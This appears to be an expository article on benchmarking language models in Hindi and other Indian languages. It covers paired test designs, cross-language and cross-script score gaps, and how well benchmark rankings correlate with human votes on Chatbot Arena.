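One MT-Bench-Hi item asks for a story beginning with an old clock that stopped years ago in a Mumbai attic. The follow-up tells the model to write it again using only six-word sentences. To do well, a model has to understand both requests, know enough about Mumbai to make the setting believable, write good Hindi and obey the limit. A low mark doesn't show which of these the model failed to do.

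A paired design gives a model two versions of the same task that differ in one respect, so the gap between the two scores mainly reflects that difference.

| To isolate | Compare |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the facts | The same question with and without a passage that contains the answer |
| Command of the language | The same question in English and in Tamil |
| Reading a script | The same question in native script and in Latin letters |
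| Producing an answer | The same question with and without answer options |
| Obedience | The same request with and without the six-word limit |

IndicQuest v2 uses the same factual questions in English and Indian languages, so scores can be compared between them. Nemotron-3-Super and Gemma-4-26B scored almost the same in Indian languages (56.4 and 57.6), but Nemotron scored higher in English (69.8 against 62.6). Nemotron therefore seems to have learned more of the facts, but its score drops more when the questions are in an Indian language. It would probably gain most from more Indian-language training, while Gemma may gain more from learning more facts. The smaller Nemotron-3.5-Lightning scored 52.9 in English and 28.2 in Indian languages, a loss of nearly half. Faulty translations or a judge that is weak in Indian languages could account for part of these losses.

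NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also compared scripts. A model they trained on Malayalam in native script solved 78.5% of school maths problems in that script but only 30.1% in Latin letters. The maths was the same, so the model must have had trouble reading or writing the romanised text. A similar model whose training included romanised text solved 73.1% of the romanised problems.

Marking one answer separately for correctness and language quality takes less work than a paired design, but the results depend on the judge. On the suite's translated version of AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the Gnani model got 4.33 for correctness but only 1.65 for language quality, a gap that a single chat score would have hidden. Gemma-4-31B got 4.89 and 4.92. The Gnani model may have answered correctly in English, as Raj and colleagues found that another version of it often did.

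### Whether scores predict usefulness

Comparing a benchmark's ranking of models with people's votes is the most direct way to test whether the benchmark predicts usefulness. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,024 studies and ran 30 models on eight widely used tests. They compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, though two tests have figures for only four of these languages.

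| Test | Task | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School maths | 0.71–0.86 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.74–0.82 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.68–0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 0.55–0.77 |
| Global MMLU | Exam questions, human translation | 0.33–0.49 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, machine translation | 0.30–0.47 |
| XNLI | Logical relation between sentences | 0.23–0.59 |
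| XQuAD | Answers from a passage | 0.11–0.30 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that maths and science tests correlate best with votes because reasoning depends less on language and translation quality. This is plausible, but XQuAD's low correlations may also come from assistants giving long answers to a test designed for short ones. CMMLU, which is made from Chinese exams, correlated at 0.68 with votes in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the two translated versions of MMLU. This supports the case for local exams such as those in MILU, but it is one comparison in one language. Human translation improved on machine translation by less than 0.03 in every language, too little to show that it made a difference.

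Skorobogat and colleagues found almost the opposite for maths. Scores on the translated contest had a correlation of −0.09 with votes on the same website, now called LMArena, and INCLUDE scores had one of −0.26. With only six model versions, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' 30 models ranged from weak to strong, while Skorobogat and colleagues deliberately picked models of similar strength. In the Hindi suite, maths and chat scores also correlate strongly across all the models but weakly among the larger ones. A maths score can therefore help a buyer rule out weak models but not choose between the best ones.

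Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation as an alternative. A model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the result with the original. The judge only has to read English, and nobody has to write reference translations. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with votes, but this was again tested on six model versions and seven languages, none of them Indian.

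The benchmark also includes a harder test, in which a text is translated from English through Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi and back to English. Gemini 3 Flash preserved the meaning well enough in 95.5% of the texts, Gemma-4-31B in 90.0%, Gemma-3-27B in 50.0% and GPT-OSS-120B in 37.5%. GPT-OSS-120B had beaten Gemma-3-27B in Hindi chat, maths and instruction following, so its low score on documents may not be entirely due to long answers. But the test doesn't show which language caused the losses, and a text can sound awkward in Tamil and still come back as good English.

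None of these correlations with votes covers an Indian language. What people ask may also differ. In the six languages that Wu and colleagues examined, writing tasks made up 30–45% of requests and maths only 3–7%. In an Indian health question that Bhat and colleagues give as an example, a woman whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything asks how to change doctors without awkwardness. A model that can answer every exam question on gynaecology could still give her useless advice.

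Model judges can score answers too generously, as Watts and colleagues found with GPT-4, so they are an imperfect substitute for people here. Pariksha and Samiksha already include human votes on Indian-language answers, and Indic LLM-Arena is collecting more. Running the same models on MILU, IndicIFEval and IndicGenBench would show which test best predicts Indian users' preferences, and whether the best predictor is the same in Hindi and Assamese.
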